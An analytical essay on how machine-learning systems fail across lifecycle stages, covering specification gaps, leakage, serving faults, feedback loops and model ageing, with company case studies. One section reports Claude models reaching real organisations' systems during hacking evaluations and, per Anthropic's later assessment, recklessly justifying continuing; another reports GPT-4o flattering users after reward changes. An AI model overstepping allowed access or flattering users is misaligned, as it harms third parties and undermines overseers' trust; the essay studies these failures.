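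On that computer, the model takes 80 milliseconds to process a photograph, but a new one arrives every 50 milliseconds. The photograph taken t seconds after the start is number 20t, and the model finishes it at 20t × 0.08 = 1.6t seconds, which is 0.6t seconds after it was taken. This delay exceeds two seconds a little more than three seconds into the first shift, and from then on every bad bottle has passed the arm before the model's answer arrives.

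The engineers could have the software discard photographs so that the model keeps up. The model would then examine at most 12.5 of every 20 bottles, and the system would find at most 0.625 × 0.98 ≈ 61% of the bad seals. If the model team switched to a larger model that found 99% of the bad seals but took 120 milliseconds per photograph, its test score would improve, but the system would find at most 41% of the bad seals.

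The unwritten assumption is that the model answers within 50 milliseconds on the plant's computer. Even a written requirement for "high performance" might not have helped. Nahar and colleagues report that data scientists may use "performance" to mean accuracy, while many software engineers take it to mean response time.

An engineer could fairly reply that the argument shows only that such failures are possible. Running the real model on the real line for ten seconds would have revealed this failure. The argument matters in practice only if people often leave important assumptions unwritten and often don't test the whole system.

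### What teams fail to tell each other

Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, collected examples of mismatches from real projects. They define a mismatch as a problem that arises from a wrong assumption about part of the system and that people could have avoided by sharing information. Between November 2019 and July 2020, they interviewed 20 practitioners who had built or deployed working systems. Two researchers independently judged whether each interview passage described a mismatch, and a third helped resolve disagreements. They found 140 mismatches, involving 232 pieces of information that nobody had passed on.

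| What the missing information concerned | Share of the 232 | Most common gap within the category |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and data, and specifications (17% each) |
| Environment where the model runs | 16% | Logs, user feedback and other measurements from use (54%) |
| Task and purpose | 15% | Business goals (29%) |
| Raw data | 10% | How, when and where people collected it (48%) |
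| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages and tools (45%) |
| Data the model meets in use | 8% | Statistics to compare with the training data (37%) |
| Training data | 6% | How people prepared it from the raw data (62%) |

Missing test material was one of the two largest gaps concerning the model itself. Some data scientists handed over their test data. Such data can be good enough for estimating accuracy, but the software engineers found that it wasn't enough to test the model inside a larger system. It didn't account for the uncertainty of a model's output, which a test has to check against an acceptable range rather than one exact value. It also contained no faulty inputs and nothing unlike the training data.

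The bottling plant's problem occurs in practice but is not typical. Judging by the study's percentages, about 5 of the 232 gaps concerned how quickly the model had to answer, and one concerned how fast data would arrive. Another 12 or so concerned the computing power available where the model would run. Lewis and colleagues then surveyed 31 practitioners, about half of them from the original interviews, on which information was important to share. All ten software engineers rated the arrival rate of data as important or very important, compared with 11 of the 16 data scientists. This small sample suggests that the data scientists who choose the model may be less likely than software engineers to ask how fast data will arrive.

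Measurements from use, such as logs and user feedback, accounted for some 20 examples in the interviews, yet they received the most "not important" ratings in the survey. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to the small number of respondents from operations. When they asked interviewees to suggest colleagues in that role, most couldn't identify anyone on their team who did it.

All the interviewees were existing contacts of the researchers, and most participants were data scientists. The definition also shaped the results by excluding problems within a single group's work and problems that sharing information could not have solved, such as too little training data. The study is therefore good evidence that specifications omit important assumptions, and of what kinds, but it cannot show what proportion of failures come from these omissions.

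### Who tests the whole system

Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, most of them outside the largest technology companies. They compared the interviews with 61 papers and sent a draft to the interviewees. Ten replied, and all generally agreed with it.

Thirteen of the organisations built the model first and designed a product around it later, 13 started with a product and added a model to it, and two developed both in parallel. Model-first teams might receive only some data and an instruction to predict something accurately. When the product came first, the model team was more likely to hear about limits on speed or memory, but people still often failed to turn the product's requirements into clear requirements for the model.

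Most requirements given to model teams concerned accuracy or data security and privacy. Only a few interviewees had been given a required response time, and only two from model teams had been given any fairness requirement. Model teams usually didn't feel responsible for testing qualities that nobody had asked them for. Evaluations may therefore rely on incomplete metrics partly because the people who choose the metrics have never been told what else matters, which connects the two criticisms that Turri and colleagues make.

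Model teams frequently told the researchers that their responsibility ended when they delivered a model evaluated for accuracy. In several organisations, the product team had no plan for testing the whole system either, or tested it only informally. Some established software companies left system testing to a separate quality assurance department that had no experience of machine learning. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how their systems behaved in use. One interviewee described a disagreement between the product and model teams over what inputs to expect, which the teams discovered only late in the project, after a lot of discussion.

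This answers the engineer's objection for at least some organisations. Testing the whole system would detect many mismatches, but it may be nobody's job.

The two organisations that developed model and product in parallel reported fewer problems, partly because data scientists could rule out unrealistic requirements early. Two cases are too few to show that parallel development is better, though, and neither interview study compared how often systems failed in more and less divided organisations. In several organisations, Nahar and colleagues could interview only one person, so they heard only one side of a disagreement. Understaffing may also cause some of what looks like siloing. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) includes a complaint from a team with one software engineer for every four machine learning scientists, which left the engineers little time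 to help. The study recommends documenting both the whole system and its components in a way that people in every role can understand.

Both sets of interviews took place before teams commonly built products on large language models trained by another company. Such a team is separated from the people who developed the model, and usually from information about it too, because the team can't inspect the training data or interview the people who prepared it. Some older problems should matter less. Lewis and colleagues heard many complaints about rewriting models in a different programming language, and they expected these to decline as more developers ran models as separate services. But a team can't learn what the model's developer assumed about its users, or whether the developer tested anything resembling the team's product, just by calling the model over the internet.

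### Entangled dependencies

Better specifications may be only a partial remedy. In ordinary software engineering, engineers divide a program into parts, specify what each part will do, and can then change one part without worrying about the rest. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argue in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that this works less well with learned components. People use machine learning precisely when they can't express the behaviour they want in ordinary code without relying on data, so they can't fully specify it either.

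The paper, by engineers at Google, summarises its principle as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns to combine all of its inputs, so if the distribution of one input changes, retraining can change the weight the model gives to each of the others. Adding or removing an input, or changing a training setting, can have the same effect.

One of the paper's examples concerns a model that takes another model's output as an input. Suppose a delivery company's first model predicts how long a drive will take, and always predicts five minutes too many. A second model, which schedules the kitchen, has learned from past orders to subtract the extra five minutes. The team responsible for the first model then corrects the error, so for a 25-minute drive the model now predicts 25 minutes instead of 30. The second model still subtracts five and plans for 20, so the kitchen's schedule is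 now wrong even though the first team's test shows an improvement.

The first team may not even know that the second model exists. Sculley and colleagues call unknown users of a model's predictions undeclared consumers. When engineers at a large company can read a model's predictions from a shared file or log, some will build on them without telling anyone, especially under a deadline. This is harder to fix than most of the mismatches Lewis and colleagues found, because the first team doesn't know there is anyone to inform.

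A group of models that vote together can also get worse when one of them improves. Suppose three classifiers label 100 images by majority vote. Each makes ten mistakes, but no two are wrong about the same image, so the majority is always right. Developers then improve one classifier so that it makes only six mistakes, all on images that another classifier also gets wrong. Its error rate falls from 10% to 6%, but the group's rises from 0% to 6%. The group had been accurate because its classifiers made different mistakes, which can't be measured by testing each classifier separately.

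Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and gave no counts, so their paper can't show how common these problems are. The entanglement would also exist without separate teams. One person who maintained both of the delivery company's models would face the same dependency, but she would know to test the second after changing the first. Sculley and colleagues think that separating research and engineering roles too much makes it harder to combine components, and they recommend putting researchers and engineers on the same teams. They also suggest that teams keep a fixed copy of any input that comes from elsewhere until they have checked the new version, though the copy may become out of date.

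### The July 2026 evaluation incidents

The people conducting a test can also make assumptions that nobody checks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. In each test, which ran in an environment built by the contractor Irregular, the model had to retrieve secret information from another machine in a fictional setting. Anthropic runs these tests without some of the safeguards on its released models to find out what the models can do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test machines are properly contained.

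Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the connection, but it does not explain what each had told the other. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Irregular later blamed this on human oversight, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

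Unlike the time limit in the bottling plant, the assumption that the machines were isolated was written down in Anthropic's instructions to the model, but nobody had checked it against the machines. The argument about stages should therefore extend beyond assumptions that appear in no specification to those in a document that nobody bases a test on, since these can also cause trouble.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and nobody at either company noticed until late July. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs in real time or reading transcripts more thoroughly could have revealed the problem sooner. Cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so a real company's system did not necessarily look out of place. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either.

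On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching its records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them. It had previously monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling was unlikely to catch so few bad runs, since a random 1% of these transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of including even one of the six.

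The search was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January, in another environment built by the same contractor. The company had found the missing transcripts while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found no further cases of similar severity.

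In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. By the September assessment, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It concluded that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they had been reckless. The misunderstanding between the two companies explains why the machines were online, but only partly explains what the models did once they were connected.

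OpenAI and Meta also reported that models had reached the internet during tests run by Irregular, according to The Record. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) describes Irregular as a single point of failure. Three competing developers had used the same outside tester, so a fault there could affect all of them.

The companies' accounts still don't fully agree. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic's July account describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. The companies may mean different things by "scenario". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that nothing in Irregular's report was "falsifiable by an outside reader".

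Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from late August 2026, admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. An earlier company-wide effort to improve security had overlooked evaluations, especially external ones. Anthropic has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to verify isolation before each evaluation, monitor runs as they happen and stop any run that goes out of bounds. It also wants testers to tell the model what it may and may not do, and to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies even if the machine is set up wrongly.

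Anthropic resumed work with outside testers instead of bringing all its testing in-house. It changed what the two sides have to tell each other and when they have to check that information.

### Reasons to keep testing separate

A fair test needs some separation from development, because a held-out score is too favourable once developers have trained on the test examples or used them to choose between models. If fifty spam filters all have a true accuracy of 94% and make independent errors, the best score among them on 1,000 test emails will average about 95.7%, purely by chance.

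This justifies hiding the test examples from the people who train the model, but the testers still need the training data to check whether any test examples have leaked into it. The testers can also tell the developers what the system is for, which properties they will measure and what result would count as a pass. For example, the developers can know that a hospital will use their model on slides from a particular scanner without seeing the slides reserved for the test.

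Developers can fix a problem more easily if they see the cases the model got wrong, but once they adjust the model to those cases, the cases are no longer held out. A team with plenty of data can use one set to find faults and reserve another for the final score. This split is much harder for a rare disease with only a few dozen labelled scans. Telling developers only their overall score carries less risk, and a decade of competition on the same image test sets did surprisingly little damage. But developers learn very little from an overall score about what to fix.

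The other reason for separating testing from development is that developers have deadlines and want their product to pass. Some of the teams that Nahar and colleagues interviewed had released inferior models because they ran out of time. A tester whose job doesn't depend on the release is in a better position to object. An outsider may also question a definition that the developers take for granted, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's use of billing codes to identify sepsis.

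Reviewers can know a developer's work well and still judge it independently. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had given the reviewers unpublished material, which let them judge the argument in more depth, and they still found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

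A reviewer's independence also depends on who controls publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or prevented its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a developer with a veto can publish favourable reviews and suppress the others, so readers learn less from a favourable review than they would if the reviewer had been free to publish any finding.

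Hiring outsiders has other limits. A contractor that depends on a developer for future work may feel much the same pressure as an employee. A quality assurance department with no experience of machine learning may be independent but not know what to test. Independence is most valuable for the final judgement on a system that could do serious harm. During development, the builders usually know more than independent testers about where the system might break, so there is little reason to stop them from running everyday tests themselves.

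The case for leaving testing to the end is the weakest. Only the test on reserved data has to come late, because developers must finish choosing between models before they use that data. They can run other tests earlier, with other data, without compromising hidden data or independent judgement. In the bottling plant, the testers could keep their reserved photographs secret and still tell the model team on the first day that 20 bottles pass the camera every second.

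## How failures begin at one stage and surface at another

The bottling plant's late answers are an invented example of a *lifecycle failure*, which begins at one stage and surfaces at another, after the system has passed the tests in between. Real lifecycle failures can begin at any point from data collection to years after release. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, reviews of published research and companies' accounts of their own mistakes, so it shows how these failures happen better than it shows how often.

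### Problems in the data

In *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google (2021) describe *data cascades*, in which a problem in the data causes a chain of harm at later stages. They interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building systems for high-stakes uses such as health care, farming and lending. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% two or more in a single project.

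In one cascade, developers trained a model to detect eye disease from clean photographs, which helped it score well. In use, small specks of dust on the images were enough to make it miss the disease. A test on equally clean images could not reveal this, but a few dozen photographs from working clinics probably would have. If the team had looked at some while it was still collecting data, it could have included dusty images in the training set.

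The researchers identified four main causes, and one person could report several.

| Cause of the cascade | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| Physical conditions differed from those in the data | 54.7% |
| Developers lacked expertise in the field where people would use the system | 43.4% |
| The people collecting the data and the developers had conflicting incentives | 32.1% |
| Organisations documented data poorly for one another | 20.8% |

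Cascades of the first kind took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, and nearly always appeared after release. Teams had many metrics for how well a model fitted its data, but few for how well the data represented the world.

The 92% is the share of interviewees who had experienced at least one cascade, not the share of projects that failed, so someone with ten successful projects and one cascade is included. Many interviewees also had to collect their own data because no suitable dataset existed, which gave data problems more opportunities to arise. Poor documentation is the clearest case of a silo, where one group lacks what another knows, and it was the least common of the four causes. Other problems, such as dust on a lens, can surprise a team even when its members share everything they know.

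### Leakage

*Leakage* happens when information about the test examples influences the model's development and inflates the test score. It can happen without anyone deliberately looking at the answers.

Suppose a researcher has blood samples from 40 people and wants to predict which of them have a disease. The laboratory has measured 10,000 genetic markers, each either present or absent, and none of them is related to the disease. An average marker matches the diagnosis in 20 of the 40 people by chance, but the best of the 10,000 will typically match in about 32. The researcher picks that marker and only then splits the people into 30 for training and 10 for testing. The marker matches the diagnosis in about 8 of the 10 test cases, so the model appears to be 80% accurate. If the researcher had split the people first and chosen a marker using only the 30 training cases, it would have matched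 in about 5 of the 10 test cases.

A good way to detect this error is to shuffle the diagnoses at the start and repeat the whole procedure. There is then nothing to learn, so a sound procedure scores about 50%. The faulty one selects another marker that matches the diagnoses by chance and scores about 80% again.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) distinguishes eight types of leakage. Four are failures to keep the test data separate from the training data, as in the example or when duplicates of a record end up in both. One is the use of an input that the model should not have, such as a prescription for blood pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. The sepsis model looked better than it was for a similar reason when evaluators counted predictions made after treatment had begun. In the remaining three, the test set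 does not match the scientific claim, for example because the training data include events from after the test period.

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews in which specialists had found leakage errors in their own fields. In 2022 they counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields, which they revised to 294 in the peer-reviewed version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). Their online list, updated in May 2024, includes 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. These totals cover only known cases and can't be converted to a rate, because some reviews reported the faulty papers without saying how many they had checked. Other reviews examined a defined set of papers. One found problems in all 62 radiology papers it covered, and another found them in 11 of 58 software engineering papers.

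Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined the data and code behind research on predicting civil wars. Researchers in that field believed that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Every paper that made this claim failed to reproduce because of leakage, and once the errors were corrected, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better. Nobody could have found the errors just by reading the papers. Peer review is not much protection in general. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 was cited more than 600 times before anyone noticed leakage in it, in 2023.

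Data leakage fits the lifecycle pattern because it begins in data preparation, goes undetected in the held-out test and usually comes to light when somebody else repeats the analysis. It fits the argument about silos less well, because a single researcher often prepares the data, trains the model and tests it. The failure occurs because the test data were not separate enough from the training data.

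### Differences between training and serving

After developers train a model, a different program usually runs it for users. If that program prepares the inputs or produces the outputs differently than the training code did, users get a slightly different system from the one that passed the tests. Engineers call this *training-serving skew*.

Suppose one of the spam filter's inputs is the number of earlier emails from the same sender. The training program counts them in a five-year archive. The live program has to answer within milliseconds, so it counts only the past week's mail. A supplier who sends one invoice a month has a count of up to 60 in training but usually 0 in service, and the model has learned that senders with no history are often spammers. If 150 of every 900 legitimate emails come from people who write this rarely, and the filter wrongly flags 5 of those 150 in testing but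 50 in service, its overall false positive rate rises from 4.4% to 9.4%. The held-out accuracy is still 94%, because the training program also computed the counts for the test emails.

The developers could catch this before release by sending the same emails through both programs and comparing the counts. This is a form of differential testing, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe as giving one input to several implementations and treating any disagreement as a sign of a fault. Testers don't need to know the right answer, but the method misses errors that all the implementations share.

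### Claude's answers in August 2025

Serving faults can also affect large language models. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for equivalent answers from all three. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains how three faults in this serving layer made Claude's answers worse for several weeks.

| Fault | Main dates | What went wrong | Affected |
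|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August to 4 September | The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | A wrong setting on TPU servers made very unlikely words or characters probable, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
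| Word selection | 25 August to 12 September | A bug in the software that prepares programs for TPUs sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

A routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the routing fault much worse on 29 August, and the worst hour came two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one person could get a long series of bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing.

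The word selection fault had a longer history. Claude produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word and choosing at random among the most probable. The TPU servers used an approximate method to find the most probable options faster. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable option occasionally disappeared in one situation, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug that made the approximate method return completely wrong results for certain combinations of model and workload. Turning on debugging tools could change the symptoms. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

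Why did the company's evaluations miss all this? One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can stumble and still finish the task that the evaluators score. Another is that Anthropic did not run quality evaluations continuously on the real production system. Simple arithmetic also works against detection. If a fault affects a share s of requests and lowers the success rate on those requests by d, then

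Drop in the overall score = s × d.

Suppose Claude normally succeeds at 80% of a set of tasks, and the wrong server cuts this to 30%, which is probably far worse than what happened. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate falls by 0.4 percentage points. A 1,000-task evaluation has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and reducing that to 0.4 would take about 38,000 tasks. With 16% affected, as in the worst hour, the drop would be 8 points and easy to detect, but only by an evaluation that went through the faulty routing during that hour. If each type of server were scored separately, the whole 50-point drop would show up on one type, and a few dozen tasks would reveal it.

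Users noticed the problems first, and Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), thanks them for detailed reports that helped the company isolate the bugs. The reports were hard to interpret because the three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers. Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

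Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation of the production system and a check for unexpected characters before each deployment. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a critic of this emphasis, the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, meaning small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Hearn is right about the word-selection bug, because a unit test could have compared the approximate method's first choice with the exact method's correct answer thousands of times before deployment. The test would still have needed to include the particular workloads that triggered the bug. It would not have helped with the routing fault, where the servers may have worked as designed but received the wrong requests.

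### Later cases in coding tools

In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. This time, the underlying models and the servers running them were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering, because some users had waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, the change had made results slightly worse and delays much shorter on most tasks. These measurements were apparently about right, but the criterion for judging them was wrong, because users preferred better answers to faster ones. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

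The change of 26 March introduced a bug. After a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to save money when the user came back. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and AI reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. A test would have found the bug before release if it had left a session idle for over an hour, resumed it for several turns and then checked whether the reasoning was still there.

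Anthropic later had two of its models review the same code change, along with the related code needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Finding the bug therefore took skill as well as information, and better communication between teams would have supplied only the information.

The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction telling Claude to keep most final answers under 100 words and its remarks between actions under 25. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. When Anthropic investigated the complaints, it removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, which showed that this line had lowered the score on one of them by 3%. Anthropic withdrew the instruction within four days of releasing it. A suitable test either already existed or was easy to assemble, but nobody had run it before the release.

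By then Anthropic had lost some goodwill because of the delays. Fortune (2026) reports that several users said they had cancelled subscriptions, and that others felt the company had dismissed their complaints for weeks. Anthropic says it began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. It now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have.

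Such an investigation can be inconclusive, as it was for OpenAI's Codex, a competing tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's search for the cause of complaints that had grown since mid-September 2025. The team found no single large fault, but it did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, lower accuracy in long conversations that the program had summarised several times, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics had shown a problem.

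Even a determined search by people with access to every part of a system can miss a fault that an outsider later finds. OpenAI's search missed a regression that *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a developer writing as johnzfitch, dates to a version released on 1 October, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The developer reported the cause in January 2026, with measurements and instructions for reproducing it, and OpenAI then fixed it.

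### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for flattering users, some testers had sensed a problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about what happened.

The failure began in training. OpenAI had been adjusting the model with reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

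Changes that are harmless separately can easily do this. As a simplified illustration, let the total reward for an answer be

Reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval,

where w is the weight on users' approval. An honest answer might score 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer gets the higher reward as long as w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. If each of three changes adds 0.15 to the weight, any one or two of them leave the honest answer ahead, and all three put the flattering answer in front. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this.

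The combined update then went through OpenAI's release tests. Offline evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good. A small number of real users tried the new model and seemed to like it. This trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it partly measured the same thing that the new training signal rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in the trial whether or not its answers were good.

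OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Several felt that this one was slightly off. They did not specifically report flattery, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. It weighed the testers' vague unease against good scores and satisfied users, and released the update.

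OpenAI began releasing the new version of the model on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so a great many conversations took place in those three or four days.

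OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It says behaviour problems can now block a release, even if the only evidence is an expert's judgement and the user trial looks good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give detailed feedback, and promised to describe known limitations when it announces updates.

OpenAI's promise to take expert testers' unease more seriously is hard to assess because the company does not report how often such hunches had been right before. If the testers feel that half of all updates are slightly off, and most of those updates turn out fine, then overruling them in April was a reasonable bet that went badly, but if they seldom complain, it was a serious mistake. A sycophancy test avoids part of this difficulty because the company can run it on earlier models to find a normal score.

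### Feedback loops

The spam filter's uncorrected mistakes can end up in its next training set. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a model changes the data that its developers later use. The loop can also make the next test misleading.

Suppose the company takes its next 1,000 test emails from live mail and uses the filter's own decisions as labels, except where users have corrected them. The filter makes the same 60 mistakes as before. Users report all 20 of the spam emails that reach their inboxes, but correct only 4 of the 40 legitimate emails sent to the spam folder. The other 36 stay labeled as spam. Measured against these labels, the filter makes only 24 mistakes, so its accuracy appears to rise from 94% to 97.6% even though it has not improved. To avoid this, the company could have people label a random sample of all incoming mail without seeing what the filter decided.

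OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case in detail. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used more and more metaphors involving goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. The habit came from a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", an optional personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

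Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used the Nerdy personality, but they contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. As the model used such words more often with the personality during training, it also used them more often without it. According to OpenAI, a habit can spread once training rewards it, particularly if developers reuse the model's own answers as examples for later training. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

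In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. They found that its use had risen by 175% since the launch, which no falling test score had revealed. The level did not seem alarming, and the company traced the cause only several months later. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to suppress that model's mentions of goblins. Comparing word frequencies in answers from successive versions would have revealed the increase before release, although someone would still have had to decide that one odd word among thousands was worth investigating.

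### Models that get worse with age

The world can change after a model is trained. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how this affects prediction errors. They tested four standard kinds of model on each of 32 datasets from hospital operations, transport, finance and weather, for a total of 128 combinations. For each combination, they repeatedly trained a model on a year of past data and tested it, without retraining, on data from a later date. They varied the starting date and the gap thousands of times so that they could compare a model's error at different ages with its error when new.

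Model performance declined with age in 91% of the cases. Some models got steadily worse, some stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly, and others kept a similar average error while their individual predictions became more erratic. Different kinds of model trained on the same data could age quite differently, so knowing that the data have changed is not enough to predict how much a given model's performance will decline.

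The study shows that ageing is common in models that predict numbers from dated records, and that it can be sudden. But the 91% includes slight declines as well as severe ones, so it does not show how soon a typical model becomes unusable. The 128 combinations share 32 datasets, and several may decline because of the same event in the same data. The study tested only this kind of forecasting, where change over time is to be expected, and not image classifiers or language models. The researchers also did not retrain any of the models, whereas many companies retrain theirs regularly.

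An ordinary random split hides the effect because it puts examples from the same months into both the training and the test data. Developers can get an early indication by training on older data and testing on newer data, which works if the future changes in roughly the way the past did. No test in 2019, for example, could have measured how well a model would predict hospital demand in 2020.

### Whether separate testing hid these failures

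Turri and colleagues' claim that testing is siloed fits the faults in Claude's serving system well. Evaluations ran apart from production, and the people reading complaints could not easily compare them with recent changes to the servers. Claude Code's forgetfulness lasted longer partly because Anthropic's staff were not all using the customers' version. OpenAI had the same problem with Codex and moved its employees to the public set-up when it began investigating.

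With GPT-4o, the people deciding on the release heard about the testers' unease but gave it less weight than the numbers. If OpenAI had connected its researchers to its release process earlier, it might have had a sycophancy score, which would have been harder to dismiss than the testers' impressions. But bringing teams together only ensures that decision-makers hear a warning. They also need a rule for when an expert and a metric disagree, which OpenAI wrote afterwards.

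Sometimes a team misses a failure because it doesn't know what to look for; it can't write a test for goblins, for example, until it suspects them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also find that most research on testing machine learning covers only the model, with limited work on integration and deployed systems. A company that wanted to test at every stage would have fewer proven methods for the later ones.

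These cases can't show how many failures joined-up testing prevents, because companies rarely publish accounts of faults they caught before release. Every entry in the last column of the table also relies on hindsight. It is much easier to name the right test after a failure than to pick it in advance from thousands of possible tests.

| Failure | Where it began | Tests it passed | Where it came to light | Test that would probably have caught it |
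|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eye disease model and dust** | Data collection | Accuracy on clean images | In use | Photographs from working clinics, during data collection and before release |
| **Leakage in research papers** | Data preparation | Held-out test and peer review | Other researchers' reanalysis | For some types, repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels before publication |
| **Claude's routing fault, 2025** | Serving | Benchmarks and safety evaluations | Users' complaints | Separate scores for each type of server, in production |
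| **Claude's word selection fault, 2025** | Serving | Benchmarks and safety evaluations | Users' complaints | Comparison of the approximate and exact methods before deployment |
| **Claude Code's lost reasoning, 2026** | Integration | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use | Users' complaints | Resuming an idle session for several turns before release |
| **Claude Code's length limit, 2026** | Integration | Several weeks of internal tests | Investigation after complaints | The broader set of evaluations, before release |
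| **GPT-4o's flattery, 2025** | Training | Offline evaluations and a user trial | The first days after release | A sycophancy test of the combined update before release |
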